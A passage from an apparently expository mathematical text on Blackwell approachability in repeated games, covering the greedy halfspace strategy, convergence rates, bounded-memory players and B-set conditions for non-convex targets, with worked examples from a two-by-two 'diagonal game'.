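The halfspace test guarantees that the player can force any halfspace containing S, so we need to check that H_t contains S. For a convex target, this follows from the choice of ψ_t as the point of S nearest to φ_t. Suppose some point z of S lay outside H_t, so that ⟨λ_t, z − ψ_t⟩ > 0. Because S is convex, the segment from ψ_t to z lies in S, and it leaves ψ_t at an acute angle to λ_t. A short step along it would therefore reach a point of S closer to φ_t than ψ_t is, which is a contradiction.

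If the player moved the boundary further in, the halfspace would cut off part of S, and the player might be unable to force it. In the diagonal game, when the average is (⅓, ⅓), the player can force z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½ but not z₁ + z₂ ≤ c for any smaller c, because the value in the direction (1, 1) is ½. If the player moved the boundary out, the halfspace would be easier to force, but the average might stop short of S. With the boundary always 0.05 from S, for example, the player could force the halfspace at every step and the average could still settle 0.05 away.

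Telgarsky allows small gaps because a game with infinitely many actions may have no best action, only better and better ones, so the player may be unable to force the halfspace that touches S exactly. With a gap of τ_t after round t, the average payoff still approaches S if the sum τ₁ + … + τ_t grows more slowly than t. Gaps that halve each round satisfy this condition, but a constant gap does not.

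The direction of the halfspace matters too. The halfspace 2z₁ + z₂ ≤ ¾ also contains D, touches it at (¼, ¼) and leaves (⅓, ⅓) outside. The player can force it with p = ¼. But if the opponent then plays Right, the payoff is (0, ¾), which lies on the wrong side of the line z₁ + z₂ = ½. The average moves to (0.25, 0.4375), which is 0.19 from D, compared with 0.125 under Blackwell's choice.

φ_t lies farther outside H_t than outside any other halfspace containing S, and this distance equals the distance from φ_t to S. In the example, (⅓, ⅓) is 0.118 outside z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½ and 0.112 outside the tilted halfspace. In Telgarsky's account of the one-round game, a hidden third participant picks λ last to hurt the player, and would pick the direction that defines H_t. In the repeated game, the player chooses the next action in response to the worst direction so far.

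### What "greedy" means

Telgarsky calls the strategy greedy because it deals only with the current projection. The next action depends on the past only through φ_t. The player doesn't model the opponent, look ahead, or use the number of rounds played, except to update the average. If the average is (½, ½), the next action is p = ½ whether 2 or 2,000 rounds have been played, even though the average then moves a third of the way toward the next payoff in the first case and only 1/2,001 of the way in the second.

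The strategy also does not minimise the distance after the next round. Suppose the average is (0.375, 0.25) after round 4, as in the last line of the table. The linear programme returns Bottom, and if the opponent plays Right, the average moves to (0.3, 0.4), at a distance of 0.158. With p = ¼, which also forces H_t, the player could have kept the next distance to about 0.112 against either reply. Step 4 allows both actions because it requires only that the next payoff lie in H_t.

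Seen from ψ_t, a payoff in H_t has no component towards φ_t, so it never pushes the average further out along the projection line. It may push the average sideways, as in round 4, but the effect of each sideways push on the distance shrinks quickly as t grows. The distance therefore falls to zero at a rate proportional to 1/√t.

### What the player has to observe

Step 1 uses only the payoffs, so, as Perchet points out, the player needs to see the resulting payoff but not the opponent's action. The player must still know the function f, because the linear programme has a constraint for every action the opponent might take.

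When the players draw their actions at random, the strategy can average different payoffs. Perchet averages the realised payoffs. Telgarsky's version for random play averages the expected payoffs, so the player must know the mix that the opponent used, and Telgarsky notes that authors disagree about what the recorded history should contain. Katz considered a player who sees only the opponent's draws. This player fixes one forcing action for each possible average in advance, so they can reconstruct the mix x_k they used in every earlier round. They then steer the average of f(x_k, b_k), where b_k is the opponent's draw in round k. In the diagonal game, a round with p = ½ against Left counts as (½, 0) whether the player drew Top or Bottom. The difference between this average and the realised one tends to zero over many rounds.

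A player who learns nothing about the opponent's moves can't track the average payoff, and so can't steer it. Suppose such a player chooses Top in a fraction p of the rounds of the diagonal game. The average payoff is (p, 0) against an opponent who always plays Left and (0, 1 − p) against one who always plays Right. One of these points is always at least 0.354 from D, the first if p is at least ½ and the second otherwise. By Katz's theorem, such a player can approach only sets that contain a forceable set, and this holds even if the opponent never mixes.

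The random signals that Katz studied can also be enough. Suppose that a referee sees both actions in the diagonal game and names the true pair to the player with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. If the true share of Top-Left rounds is s, its expected share of the signals is 0.1 + 0.6s. A player who hears "Top-Left" in 34% of rounds can infer that s is about 0.4. Katz's proof generalises this calculation. The player runs Blackwell's strategy in a substitute game whose payoffs are the signal frequencies, and inverting a matrix translates the result back to the original game. The inverse exists when the signal distributions are linearly independent. *On an unified framework for approachability in games with or without signals* later covered both kinds of game, with and without signals, in one theory.

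### What the player has to remember

The player only has to remember the d coordinates of the average and the number of rounds. But the number of rounds grows without limit, and storing the average exactly takes more and more digits. *No-Regret with Bounded Computational Capacity* (Lehrer and Solan, 2003) studies what a player can do with a fixed amount of memory, either with k-bounded recall, where the player sees only the last k pairs of actions, or with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that changes state after each round.

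For a convex approachable target S, either kind of player can bring the average payoff as close to S as desired by restarting Blackwell's strategy every n rounds and ignoring payoffs from earlier blocks. By the end of each block, the expected distance from that block's average payoff to S is at most a constant times 1/√n. The long-run average is the mean of the block averages, and because S is convex, the mean of points close to S is also close to S. Longer blocks bring the long-run average closer, but for a fixed n its distance from S need not tend to zero.

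An automaton that stored the full history of a block of 100 rounds in a two-by-two game would need about 5 × 10⁵⁹ states. Lehrer and Solan point out that the strategy needs only the number of times each pair of actions has occurred, which takes 4,421,275 states. The diagonal game has only three distinct payoffs, and counting those takes 171,700 states.

Bounded recall poses another difficulty, because a player who sees only the last n rounds cannot tell where the current block began. In Lehrer and Solan's solution, the player marks the start of each block by repeating one fixed action slightly more than √n times, and at other times inserts a different action whenever such a run might otherwise occur by accident. This uses at most about 2√n rounds per block, or 202 rounds in a block of 10,000. With recall k, the average payoff ends up within a constant times 1/√k of the target.

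Convexity is essential to these constructions. *Approachability with bounded memory* (Lehrer and Solan, 2009) proves that a closed set is approachable with bounded recall exactly when it contains a convex approachable set, and that the same condition holds for finite automata. A companion paper, *Excludability and Bounded Computational Capacity Strategies* (Lehrer and Solan, 2003), shows that the opponent can exclude every closed set that does not contain one when the player has bounded recall.

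#### Why a sliding window can fail

A simpler way to save memory is to apply the ordinary rule to only the last m rounds instead of the whole history. In *Better-reply dynamics with bounded recall* (2008), Zapechelnyuk studied this for a player who wants to do as well as the best single action in hindsight, a goal that can be written as an approachable target. Zapechelnyuk showed that the player may fail no matter how large m is or which of a broad class of simple strategies the player uses.

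An opponent who moves in a cycle can cause this kind of failure. In the matching game, the player scores 1 for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the player replies to whichever opponent action was more frequent in the last 10 rounds, while the opponent repeats a cycle of seven Lefts and then seven Rights. When a run of Lefts begins, the last 10 rounds contain seven Rights and three Lefts. Rights stay in the majority for the first five Lefts, so the player chooses Bottom and scores 0. The counts are tied at the sixth, and the player is certain to choose Top only at the seventh. If the player breaks the tie with a coin toss, the expected score over the seven rounds is 1.5, or about 0.21 per round, and the same happens in the run of Rights. Always playing Top would score ½ per round on average.

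Making the window longer doesn't help, because the opponent can lengthen the runs in the same proportion. As the window grows, the player's score in this example tends to 2/7, still well below ½. *Online Learning with Bounded Recall* (2022) shows more generally that an opponent can make any rule that treats the last M rounds alike, ignoring their order, lose a constant amount per round relative to the best fixed action.

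The block strategy uses no more memory, but it depends on the order of the rounds, since the player knows where each block starts. Within a block no payoff drops out of the average, whereas a sliding window adds one payoff and removes another every round. The player controls the direction of the new payoff but not of the one removed, so forcing H_t no longer limits how far the window's average can move away from the target.

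### When no action works

A convex target is not approachable if the strategy ever requires a halfspace that the player cannot force, which happens when the smallest w in the linear programme is above 0. If the target isn't convex, a positive minimum does not by itself rule out approachability, because H_t need not contain the target.

The same calculation also produces an opponent strategy that excludes S. Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value, and in this case the dual is the opponent's side of the matrix game:

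maximise u
subject to Σ_b y_b M(a, b) ≥ u for every a,
Σ_b y_b = 1, and y_b ≥ 0 for every b.

Its solution y is a mixed action for which ⟨λ_t, f(x, y)⟩ is at least ⟨λ_t, ψ_t⟩ + w for every x. An opponent who repeats y from the first round keeps the average at least w/‖λ_t‖ from S, where ‖λ_t‖ is the length of λ_t. If the opponent starts later, the weight of the earlier payoffs in the average shrinks to zero, so the bound holds in the limit.

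The diagonal game with the cap lowered to ⅛ shows this in three rounds. After Top-Left the average is (1, 0), and after Bottom-Left it is (½, 0). The projection is now (⅛, ⅛) in both cases, but the programme still returns Bottom, with w equal to −0.094 and then −0.031. Nothing has gone wrong so far. When the opponent switches to Right, the average becomes (⅓, ⅓), λ = (5/24, 5/24) and ⟨λ, ψ⟩ = 5/96. The matrix is:

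| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.156 | −0.052 |
| Bottom | −0.052 | 0.156 |

The player's best choice is p = ½, which gives w = 5/96 ≈ 0.052. The dual solution is the even mix of Left and Right, the excluding mix found earlier for this target. Dividing w by ‖λ‖ ≈ 0.295 gives 0.177, which is again the distance from the target at which that mix keeps the average payoff.

Such a certificate is easy to check. Given λ and y, one computes ⟨λ, f(a, y)⟩ for each action a of the player and compares the smallest result with σ_S(λ). The check is useful when w is positive but tiny, since a rounding error in the linear programme could also make w positive.

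A player who finds a positive w can still continue with a larger target. Enlarging S by a distance δ in every direction raises σ_S(λ) by δ‖λ‖, so δ must be at least w/‖λ_t‖ for the player to force the halfspace in this direction. With the cap at ⅛, this bound is the 0.177 found earlier, which is enough for every direction. In other games, the player may encounter a worse direction in a later round and have to enlarge the target again.

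## How fast the average payoff reaches the target

When the player forces the half-space H_t, the next payoff cannot push the average further out along the line from its projection on the target. A short calculation then bounds the distance to the target after every round. Most later results on speed come from adjusting one term of that calculation.

### The distance recursion

Let ρ_t = ‖φ_t − ψ_t‖ be the distance from the average payoff to the target S after t rounds, and let f_{t+1} be the payoff of round t + 1. Since (t+1)φ_{t+1} = tφ_t + f_{t+1}, subtracting (t+1)ψ_t from both sides gives

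(t+1)(φ_{t+1} − ψ_t) = t(φ_t − ψ_t) + (f_{t+1} − ψ_t).

Taking the squared length of both sides gives

(t+1)²‖φ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖² = t²ρ_t² + 2t⟨φ_t − ψ_t, f_{t+1} − ψ_t⟩ + ‖f_{t+1} − ψ_t‖².

The player's action forces H_t, so the inner product is at most 0 and we can drop the middle term. The last term is at most K², where K is the largest distance between a payoff and a point of the target. On the left, ψ_t belongs to S, so the distance from φ_{t+1} to S is at most its distance to ψ_t. Therefore

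(t+1)²ρ_{t+1}² ≤ t²ρ_t² + K².

If φ_t already lies in S, then ρ_t = 0 and the inequality holds whatever the player does. The quantity t²ρ_t² therefore starts at 0 and grows by at most K² per round, so it is at most tK² after t rounds. Dividing by t² and taking the square root gives

ρ_t ≤ K/√t.

In the diagonal game, the two points furthest apart are (1, 0) and the lower end of D, so K = 1. The average payoff is within 0.1 of D after 100 rounds and within 0.01 after 10,000. The bound doesn't depend on the opponent's choices, so T = K²/ε² rounds are enough to get within ε of the target against any opponent.

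The recursion can hold with equality. After three rounds of the earlier example, the average was (⅓, ⅓) and 9ρ₃² = 0.125. In round 4, the payoff (½, 0) lay on the boundary of the halfspace, at a squared distance of 0.125 from ψ. The recursion therefore bounds 16ρ₄² by 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, and the actual distance, ρ₄ = 0.125, gives exactly 0.25.

### Which constant

Sources give the same 1/√t rate but different constants. Lee and colleagues give 2L/√t, where L bounds the length of the payoffs, and lecture notes from Columbia University give 2/√t. Perchet proves one bound whose constant is twice the length of the longest payoff, and another whose constant is that length plus the length of the longest relevant target point. Shimkin (2016) writes in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* that Blackwell's own argument gives the constant K.

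The bounds K/√t and 2L/√t are compatible. If every payoff has length at most L, so does every target point in the convex hull of the payoffs. A payoff and such a target point are then at most 2L apart, so K ≤ 2L. In the diagonal game, L = 1 and K = 1, so a guarantee of 0.01 takes 40,000 rounds with 2L/√t and 10,000 with K/√t. L also depends on where the origin is. Adding (10, 10) to every payoff and to the target doesn't change the game, but it raises L from 1 to about 14.9 and leaves K at 1.

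Telgarsky defines γ as a bound on the length of the payoffs but uses it in the proof as a bound on the gap, so the stated rate is correct if we read γ as K. We use K throughout. If the target is unbounded, the player can first restrict it to the part inside the hull, which makes K at most the largest distance between two payoffs.

The number of coordinates and the number of actions affect the bound only through K, which can grow with the dimension. For example, if each of d coordinates can be off by 1, K can be as large as √d.

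### When the players draw their actions

If the players draw their actions at random, forcing H_t controls only the expected payoff. A single drawn payoff can land outside the halfspace, so we can no longer drop the middle term of the recursion. The expected value of that term given the history is still at most 0, so taking expectations gives E[ρ_t²] ≤ K²/t. The expected distance is at most K/√t, as before, but K is now computed from the payoffs of pure actions. In the diagonal game, K is still 1.

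A bound on the expected distance in each round leaves open whether the average will wander off again later. Perchet rules this out with a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. In terms of K, we can use

Z_t = ρ_t² + K²(1/(t+1)² + 1/(t+2)² + …).

The recursion lets the expected value of ρ² rise by at most K²/(t+1)² in round t + 1, and the sum loses exactly that term. The sum is less than 1/t, so the expected value of Z_t is at most 2K²/t. By Doob's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a level c is at most its starting expectation divided by c. Since Z_t is at least ρ_t², the probability that the distance is η or more in any round from t onwards is at most

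2K²/(η²t).

In the diagonal game, the probability that the average is ever 0.1 or more from D after round 10,000 is at most 2%.

For convex targets, Perchet proves a bound that falls exponentially. If payoffs have length at most 1, the probability that the distance to the target exceeds 2/√m + η in some round m ≥ t is at most 4·exp(−η²t/32). For η = 0.1, this bound is 18% at t = 10,000, which is weaker than the supermartingale bound. At t = 100,000 it is about 10⁻¹³, while the supermartingale bound is 0.2%.

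A player who sees the opponent's draws b_t can get an exponential bound more directly by steering the average of f(x_t, b_t), which Katz's player also uses. The recursion then involves no randomness, so this average is certain to be within K/√t of the target. The realised average differs from it only through the randomness of the player's own draws. Que sais-je?'s blog post *Blackwell Approachability* carries out this argument and attributes the strategy to a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

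In the diagonal game, the error from one draw lies in an interval of length 1 in one coordinate and is zero in the other. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded random errors is likely to stray from zero. Here it implies that the average error in a given coordinate after t rounds exceeds 0.07 in size with probability at most 2·exp(−0.0098t). Summing this bound over both coordinates and all rounds from 10,000 onwards gives less than 10⁻³⁹. The realised average therefore stays within 0.11 of D from round 10,000 onwards with probability greater than 1 − 10⁻³⁹. The 18% above is mostly due to loose constants.

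When the target is convex, Perchet's inequality gives a bound of this kind for Blackwell's original strategy, which steers the realised average. The post, however, says that this strategy does not lead to such a bound.

### Why 1/√t cannot be improved in general

Suppose the player receives +1 when the actions match and −1 when they differ, and the target is {0}. The target is approachable because the player can mix evenly and get an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent. But if the opponent mixes evenly, each payoff is a fair coin flip whatever the player does. Perchet uses such a sequence of flips to show that the bound is tight. The average of t independent flips has E[ρ_t²] = 1/t, which equals the bound K²/t with K = 1. The expected distance is about 0.80/√t.

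The only noise in this example comes from drawing the actions. If we counted expected payoffs, the player could choose the even mix every round and stay at 0. In a slightly larger game, the rate can be this slow even with expected payoffs. Let the opponent choose b = +1 or b = −1, and let the payoff be (0, −b) for Top and (b, 0) for Bottom. The target is the quadrant where both coordinates are at most 0. This target passes the response test because the player can answer a positive average b with Top and a negative one with Bottom.

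If the player chooses Top with probability p, the expected payoff is ((1−p)b, −pb), whose coordinates differ by b. Suppose the opponent picks b by a fair coin toss each round. The running totals of the two coordinates differ by the sum of the tosses, whose absolute value averages about 0.80√t, while the sum of the two totals averages 0. The larger total is half the sum plus half the absolute difference, so it averages about 0.40√t. Dividing by t shows that the expected distance from the average payoff to the quadrant is at least about 0.40/√t, whatever the player's strategy.

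Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning*, studied this connection with random sequences in general. They allowed payoffs in infinite-dimensional spaces, where averages of bounded random steps may not converge even when each step is zero on average. They proved that a closed convex target is approachable if and only if the one-round condition holds and such averages converge.

### Targets that the player reaches faster

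The average can reach some targets much faster than the general bound suggests. One example is {(a, a): 0 ≤ a ≤ ½}, which extends the diagonal segment D. The coordinates of the average add up to at most 1, so its closest point in this target is always its perpendicular projection onto the diagonal. If the first coordinate is larger, the player has to force z₁ ≤ z₂, which only Bottom does. If the second is larger, only Top works. The greedy player therefore always plays the action whose coordinate is smaller.

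Let B be the running total of the first coordinate minus that of the second. When B is positive the player chooses Bottom, which lowers B by some amount between 0 and 1. When B is negative, Top raises it by some amount between 0 and 1. So B never leaves the interval from −1 to 1, and

ρ_t = |B|/(√2·t) ≤ 0.71/t.

This matches the guarantee of the imitation rule, which ensures a distance of 0.01 after 71 rounds, compared with 10,000 under the general bound. Since the player uses only pure actions, the same guarantee holds for realised payoffs. Shimkin points out that the noise from the player's draws disappears whenever pure actions are enough to force every halfspace.

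The general recursion is loose here because it measures the distance from φ_{t+1} to the old projection ψ_t. A payoff that moves the average along the diagonal increases its distance to ψ_t but not to the target. The recursion also drops the middle term, which is often strictly negative in this game.

With the cap at ¼, the average can project onto the upper end of D, and the projection then stays there. The player has to mix almost evenly, and each payoff lands about 0.354 to one side of (¼, ¼). If the opponent alternates between Left and Right, these sideways moves nearly cancel, but t²ρ_t² still grows by about ⅛ per round because each payoff's offset from (¼, ¼) is almost at right angles to the projection line. So ρ_t is close to 0.354/√t. The table uses the equalising action that the linear programme returns and starts from Top-Left, as before.

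| Rounds | General bound | D, alternating opponent | Longer target, any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.132 | at most 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.037 | at most 0.0071 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0036 | at most 0.00007 |

Perchet and Mannor (2013), in *Approachability, fast and slow*, characterised the possible rates without restricting the opponent's behaviour. Whether a set can be approached at the rate 1/t depends on both its geometry and properties of the game. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) is about the best possible constant. It rewrites every problem so that the target is the region where all coordinates are at most 0, and takes the total excess in the worst coordinate as the loss. The constant is the limit, as T grows, of the smallest worst-case loss that any strategy can guarantee over T rounds, divided by √T. For the longer diagonal, the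 constant is zero because the total excess never grows.

#### Smooth boundaries

Shimkin found that the greedy strategy is also fast when the target is bounded and convex, with a smooth boundary of limited curvature. In round t the average moves by at most K/t, for some constant K. Its projection onto the target moves no further than that, so the direction of the halfspace changes only slightly. A payoff in the old halfspace therefore lies outside the new one by at most C/t, where C is the curvature bound times K times the largest distance between two payoffs. So tρ_t grows by at most C/t per round, and ρ_t is at most of order log t/t.

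For example, the set of points within 0.1 of D has rounded ends of curvature 10, which gives C ≈ 15.6. After a million rounds, the distance from this set is at most about 0.00023, compared with 0.0011 under the general bound. The general bound is tighter before about 25,000 rounds.

Shimkin also states this result for drawn actions, but it does not hold for them in general. Suppose the payoffs of the coin game are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the target is the disc of radius 1 centred at (−1, 0), which touches the origin. If the opponent mixes evenly, the average lies to the right of the origin, outside the disc, about half the time, so its expected distance from the disc is about 0.40/√t. After a million rounds this is 0.0004, while the logarithmic formula gives 0.00009. For expected payoffs the argument is sound if the bound includes an extra term, a constant divided by t, to account for the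 round in which the average last left the target.

#### What "optimal" refers to

*Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* calls 1/√t the optimal rate, which holds for the worst game, as the coin flips confirm. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* says that Blackwell's strategy does not in general achieve the optimal rate, because another strategy may be faster in an individual game. So the 0.354/√t in the table describes the greedy player and does not limit every player who wants to reach D.

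### Errors and unequal weights

A linear programme returns an approximate answer, so the player may force the halfspace only up to some error. Suppose the inner product in the middle term is at most ε_t instead of 0. The recursion then gains 2tε_t in round t + 1, and summing gives

ρ_t² ≤ K²/t + (2/t²)(1·ε₁ + 2·ε₂ + … + (t−1)·ε_{t−1}).

With a constant error ε, the last part is at most ε, so the average ends up within √ε of the target. An error of one in a million can leave the average 0.001 away. If ε_t tends to 0, so does the distance. When the players draw their actions at random, Perchet proves convergence with probability 1 if the sum of ε_t/t is also finite, and shows that convex targets do not need this condition.

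Telgarsky's tolerances τ_t measure the error differently, as the distance between the target and the boundary of the halfspace. The inner product is then at most τ_tρ_t, which shrinks as the average gets closer. Writing u_t = tρ_t, the recursion becomes

u_{t+1}² ≤ u_t² + 2τ_tu_t + K² ≤ (u_t + τ_t)² + K²,

and by induction

ρ_t ≤ K/√t + (τ₁ + … + τ_{t−1})/t.

The tolerances thus add at most their average to the bound on the distance. Telgarsky assumes that the tolerances add up to at most K and obtains a waiting time of 3K²/ε², which is 30,000 rounds for ε = 0.01 in the diagonal game. The bound above gives only about 10,200 rounds.

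The same inequality covers outright mistakes. If the player chooses an arbitrary action in m rounds, each mistake adds no more to the bound than a tolerance of K would, so ρ_t ≤ K/√t + mK/t. Lee and colleagues instead account for mistakes by multiplying the original bound by √(1+2m). With ten mistakes in 10,000 rounds of the diagonal game, their bound is 0.046 and the additive bound is 0.011.

#### Weighted averages

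Sometimes rounds count unequally, for instance because they last for different lengths of time. Let round s have weight ω_s, and let Ω_t be the sum of the first t weights. If the player applies the greedy strategy to the weighted average, the derivation goes through with Ω_t in place of t, and

ρ_t ≤ K·√(ω₁² + … + ω_t²)/Ω_t.

Equal weights give K/√t again. Weights proportional to s give about 1.15K/√t, so the player can emphasise recent rounds with only a slightly larger bound. Perchet states that all weights of the form s^α with α > −1 keep the 1/√t rate, but the formula gives this only for α > −½. With α = −¾, the first few rounds count so heavily that the bound falls only like t^(−1/4), and the coin game attains that rate.

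If the player discounts past payoffs by a fixed fraction each round, the bound no longer falls to zero. With a discount of 1% per round, it levels off at about 0.071K, because the weighted average depends mainly on the last few hundred rounds.

### When the convex target is out of reach

If a convex target is not approachable, the smallest w in the linear programme may come out positive, but the player can simply use the action that attains it. Perchet shows that the average payoff then gets as close to the target as the opponent can be made to allow. Let

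δ = max over y of min over x of the distance from f(x, y) to S.

For each mixed action of the opponent, the player has a reply that puts the payoff within δ of S. The set S^δ of all points within δ of S is therefore response-satisfiable. Since it is also convex, it is approachable.

The player does not need to know δ to approach S^δ. For an average outside S^δ, the projections onto S and S^δ lie on the same line, so both targets give the same direction λ. The action that minimises the largest value of ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩ over y depends only on λ. An unchanged greedy strategy aimed at S is therefore also a greedy strategy for S^δ. A payoff and a point of S^δ are at most K + δ apart, so

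ρ_t ≤ δ + (K + δ)/√t.

This is convenient because finding δ is at least as hard as deciding whether S is approachable, which is NP-hard. No strategy can guarantee a limiting distance below δ, since the opponent can repeat the worst y and keep the average payoff at least δ from S.

For the diagonal segment capped at ⅛, δ is √2/8 ≈ 0.177, as found earlier. After 10,000 rounds, the average payoff is therefore within 0.189 of the segment against any opponent.

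The player can do better against weaker opponents. If the first round is Top-Left and the opponent plays Left from then on, the greedy player always responds with Bottom, and the average after t rounds, (1/t, 0), tends to the lower end of the segment.

*Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) studies how to guarantee such gains in general. The player fixes a reply to every opponent action, for example the one whose payoff is closest to the target. If the opponent uses only actions from some convex set Q, the average should approach the convex hull of the payoffs from the replies to Q, even though the player does not know Q in advance. With the cap at ⅛, suppose the opponent always plays Left with probability q ≥ 0.9. The replies p = 1−q then give payoffs (q(1−q), q(1−q)), whose coordinates are at most 0.09, so this hull lies inside the target.

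An earlier method by Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin used calibrated forecasts of the opponent's actions and needed a number of rounds that grew exponentially with the dimension of the opponent's action set. Marinov and colleagues reach the smaller set at a rate of T^(−1/4) with an efficient algorithm and T^(−1/3) with a slower one. They reach T^(−1/2) when the opponent's action set has dimension at most two, which includes the diagonal game. They also prove that no bound for this problem can depend only on the size of the payoffs, as K/√t does for ordinary approachability. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm can achieve T^(−1/2) in higher dimensions.

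## Targets that are not convex: Blackwell's B-set condition

The greedy halfspace strategy uses convexity in only one step. When the target is convex, the halfspace H_t contains all of it, so the halfspace test guarantees an action that forces H_t. When the target is not convex, H_t can cut off part of it, and the test no longer applies. For such targets, Blackwell assumed directly that, for each halfspace the strategy could require, the player has an action that forces it.

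### The condition from outside

A closed set S is a B-set if, for every point z outside S, there are a point π of S nearest to z and a mixed action x of the player with

⟨f(x, y) − π, z − π⟩ ≤ 0 for every y.

This is the inequality in step 4 of the strategy, with z in place of the average payoff. In the plane, the line through π perpendicular to the segment from π to z separates z from every payoff that x can produce.

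The line passes through π, not z. Perchet's text places it at z, but the adjacent formula places it at π. Suppose the player alone chooses between the payoffs 0 and 1, the target is {0}, and the average is currently 1. If the boundary were at z, the player could choose 1 in every round, since that payoff is no further out than z. The average would then stay at 1, so the strategy would fail. With the boundary at π, the player has to choose 0.

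Sources also differ on which points z to check. As Soulaimani, Quincampoix and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated Games and Qualitative Differential Games*, check every point outside S. Fournier, Kuperwasser and colleagues (2017), in *Approachability with Constraints*, check only those in the convex hull of the game's payoffs, since the average never leaves the hull. For example, if we add the point (5, 5) to the segment D in the diagonal game, the enlarged set fails the first version, because the nearest target point to (4, 4) is (5, 5) and the player cannot force any payoff that far out. It passes the second, because D is nearer than (5, 5) to every possible average. The difference is harmless, because the player can always remove the part of the target outside the hull.

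### The condition from inside

We can also start from a point e of the target and look outwards. A vector p is a proximal normal to S at e if e is a nearest point of S to e + p. In other words, the open ball around e + p with radius ‖p‖ contains no point of S. As Soulaimani and colleagues proved that S is a B-set exactly when

min over x of max over y of ⟨p, f(x, y) − e⟩ ≤ 0

for every point e of S and every proximal normal p at e.

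The two conditions describe the same pairs of points. Setting z = e + p and π = e gives z − π = p, which turns the second inequality into the first. The conditions differ only when a point z has several nearest points, in which case the outside condition requires a suitable action for just one of them and the inside condition requires one for each.

We can close this gap by considering the midpoint between e and e + p. Any other point of S as near to the midpoint as e would lie inside the ball around e + p, which contains no points of S. So e is the midpoint's only nearest point in S, and the outside condition has to supply an action for e. The direction from e is the same for both the midpoint and e + p, so that action also works for e + p. With a B-set, the player can therefore break ties between nearest points in any way.

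Perchet points out that, under the inside condition, approachability can also be understood as keeping the average from escaping the target. Each round moves the average slightly towards the new payoff, so an average at e moves in the direction f(x, y) − e. Under the condition, the player can keep this movement from pointing outwards along p.

As Soulaimani and colleagues make this precise in a continuous-time version of the game, showing that B-sets are exactly the closed sets in which a player who can react instantly to the opponent can keep the average forever. If the average starts outside S, the player chooses a point of S and copies the actions that would keep an average starting there inside S. Both averages then receive the same payoffs, so the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The distance to S at time t is at most 2M/t, where M is the length of the longest payoff. In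 the repeated game, the player has to commit before seeing the opponent's action, and the coin-tossing games of the previous section show that the rate can then be as slow as 1/√t.

#### B-sets on the number line

When payoffs are single numbers, a proximal normal points either left or right. Let v be the largest number the player can keep the expected payoff at or above, and v′ the smallest number the player can keep it at or below. If a point of S has a gap on its right, the player must be able to keep the expected payoff at or below that point, so the point must be at least v′. Likewise, a point with a gap on its left must be at most v.

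If the player alone chooses whether the payoff is 0 or 1, then v = 1 and v′ = 0, and every nonempty closed subset of [0, 1] is a B-set, including {0, 1}. In the matching game v and v′ are both ½, and {0, ½, 1} is not a B-set because 0 has a gap on its right and the player cannot hold the payoff at 0. The player can still approach the set by mixing evenly, which makes the average payoff converge to ½.

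Sorin (2021), in *Dynamics in Games*, gives the full rule for approachable sets on the line. If v ≥ v′, a closed set is approachable when it contains a point between v′ and v. If v ≤ v′, it has to contain the whole interval from v to v′. For instance, if the opponent alone chooses between 0 and 1, they can bring the average to any point of [0, 1], so the target has to contain the whole interval.

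### The strategy and its bound

Blackwell proved that every B-set is approachable, and the same greedy strategy works. After each round, the player finds a point ψ_t in the set nearest to the average φ_t and plays the action given by the definition for z = φ_t.

The proof of the distance bound also carries over. The recursion in the previous section uses two facts: ψ_t belongs to S, and the next payoff satisfies ⟨f_{t+1} − ψ_t, φ_t − ψ_t⟩ ≤ 0. Neither depends on convexity, so

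ρ_t ≤ K/√t

for every B-set, where K is again the largest distance between a payoff and a point of the target.

When S is not convex, the point of S nearest the average can jump from one part of S to another after a tiny change in the average. The recursion still holds because it bounds the new distance to S by the distance from the new average to the old nearest point. If another point of S is now nearer, the true distance is smaller than this bound.

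When the players draw their actions at random, the bound on the expected distance and the supermartingale bound on late excursions also hold for every B-set. Perchet's proof of an exponential bound requires convexity because it uses the convexity of the distance to a convex set. A player who sees the opponent's draws can still get an exponential bound by steering the average of f(x_t, b_t), since moving a point never changes its distance to a set by more than the length of the move. The same method lets As Soulaimani and colleagues turn strategies for expected payoffs into strategies for drawn actions.

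In games with infinitely many actions, the player may be unable to force the halfspace that touches S exactly. For these games, Telgarsky defines a slightly wider class, A-sets, which the player can still approach. When each player has finitely many actions to mix, A-sets and B-sets are the same.

### Convex sets as a special case

If S is convex, p is a proximal normal at e exactly when ⟨p, c − e⟩ ≤ 0 for every c in S. The halfspace {x : ⟨p, x⟩ ≤ ⟨p, e⟩} then contains S, and ⟨p, e⟩ equals the support function σ_S(p). The inside condition becomes v(p) ≤ σ_S(p), which is the halfspace test. If S is bounded, every direction is a proximal normal at some point, so the condition covers all the halfspaces in the test. If S is unbounded, the player can first intersect it with the convex hull of the payoffs.

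Enlarging a convex set to another convex set can only raise σ_S, so a B-set stays a B-set. Without convexity, enlarging a B-set can create new boundary points where the condition fails.

### Why the response test is not enough

If a closed set fails the response test, the opponent can exclude it by repeating the mixed action that the player cannot answer, whether or not the set is convex. Every approachable closed set must therefore pass the test, but a set that is not convex can pass without being approachable. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) calls a set that passes a "D-set".

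Telgarsky shows this with the diagonal game. Up to a boundary point, the target consists of two arms, the points (a, 0) and the points (0, a), with a between ½ and 1. Suppose the player knows the probability q that the opponent plays Left. If q is at least ½, Top gives (q, 0), which lies on the first arm. Otherwise, Bottom gives (0, 1−q), which lies on the second. The target therefore passes the response test.

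The opponent can nevertheless keep the average away from both arms. Swapping p and q leaves the payoff (pq, (1−p)(1−q)) unchanged, so the opponent can use the player's strategy for the longer diagonal, playing Left when the first coordinate of the average is smaller and Right when the second is. By the earlier argument for the player, the average then stays within 0.71/t of the diagonal.

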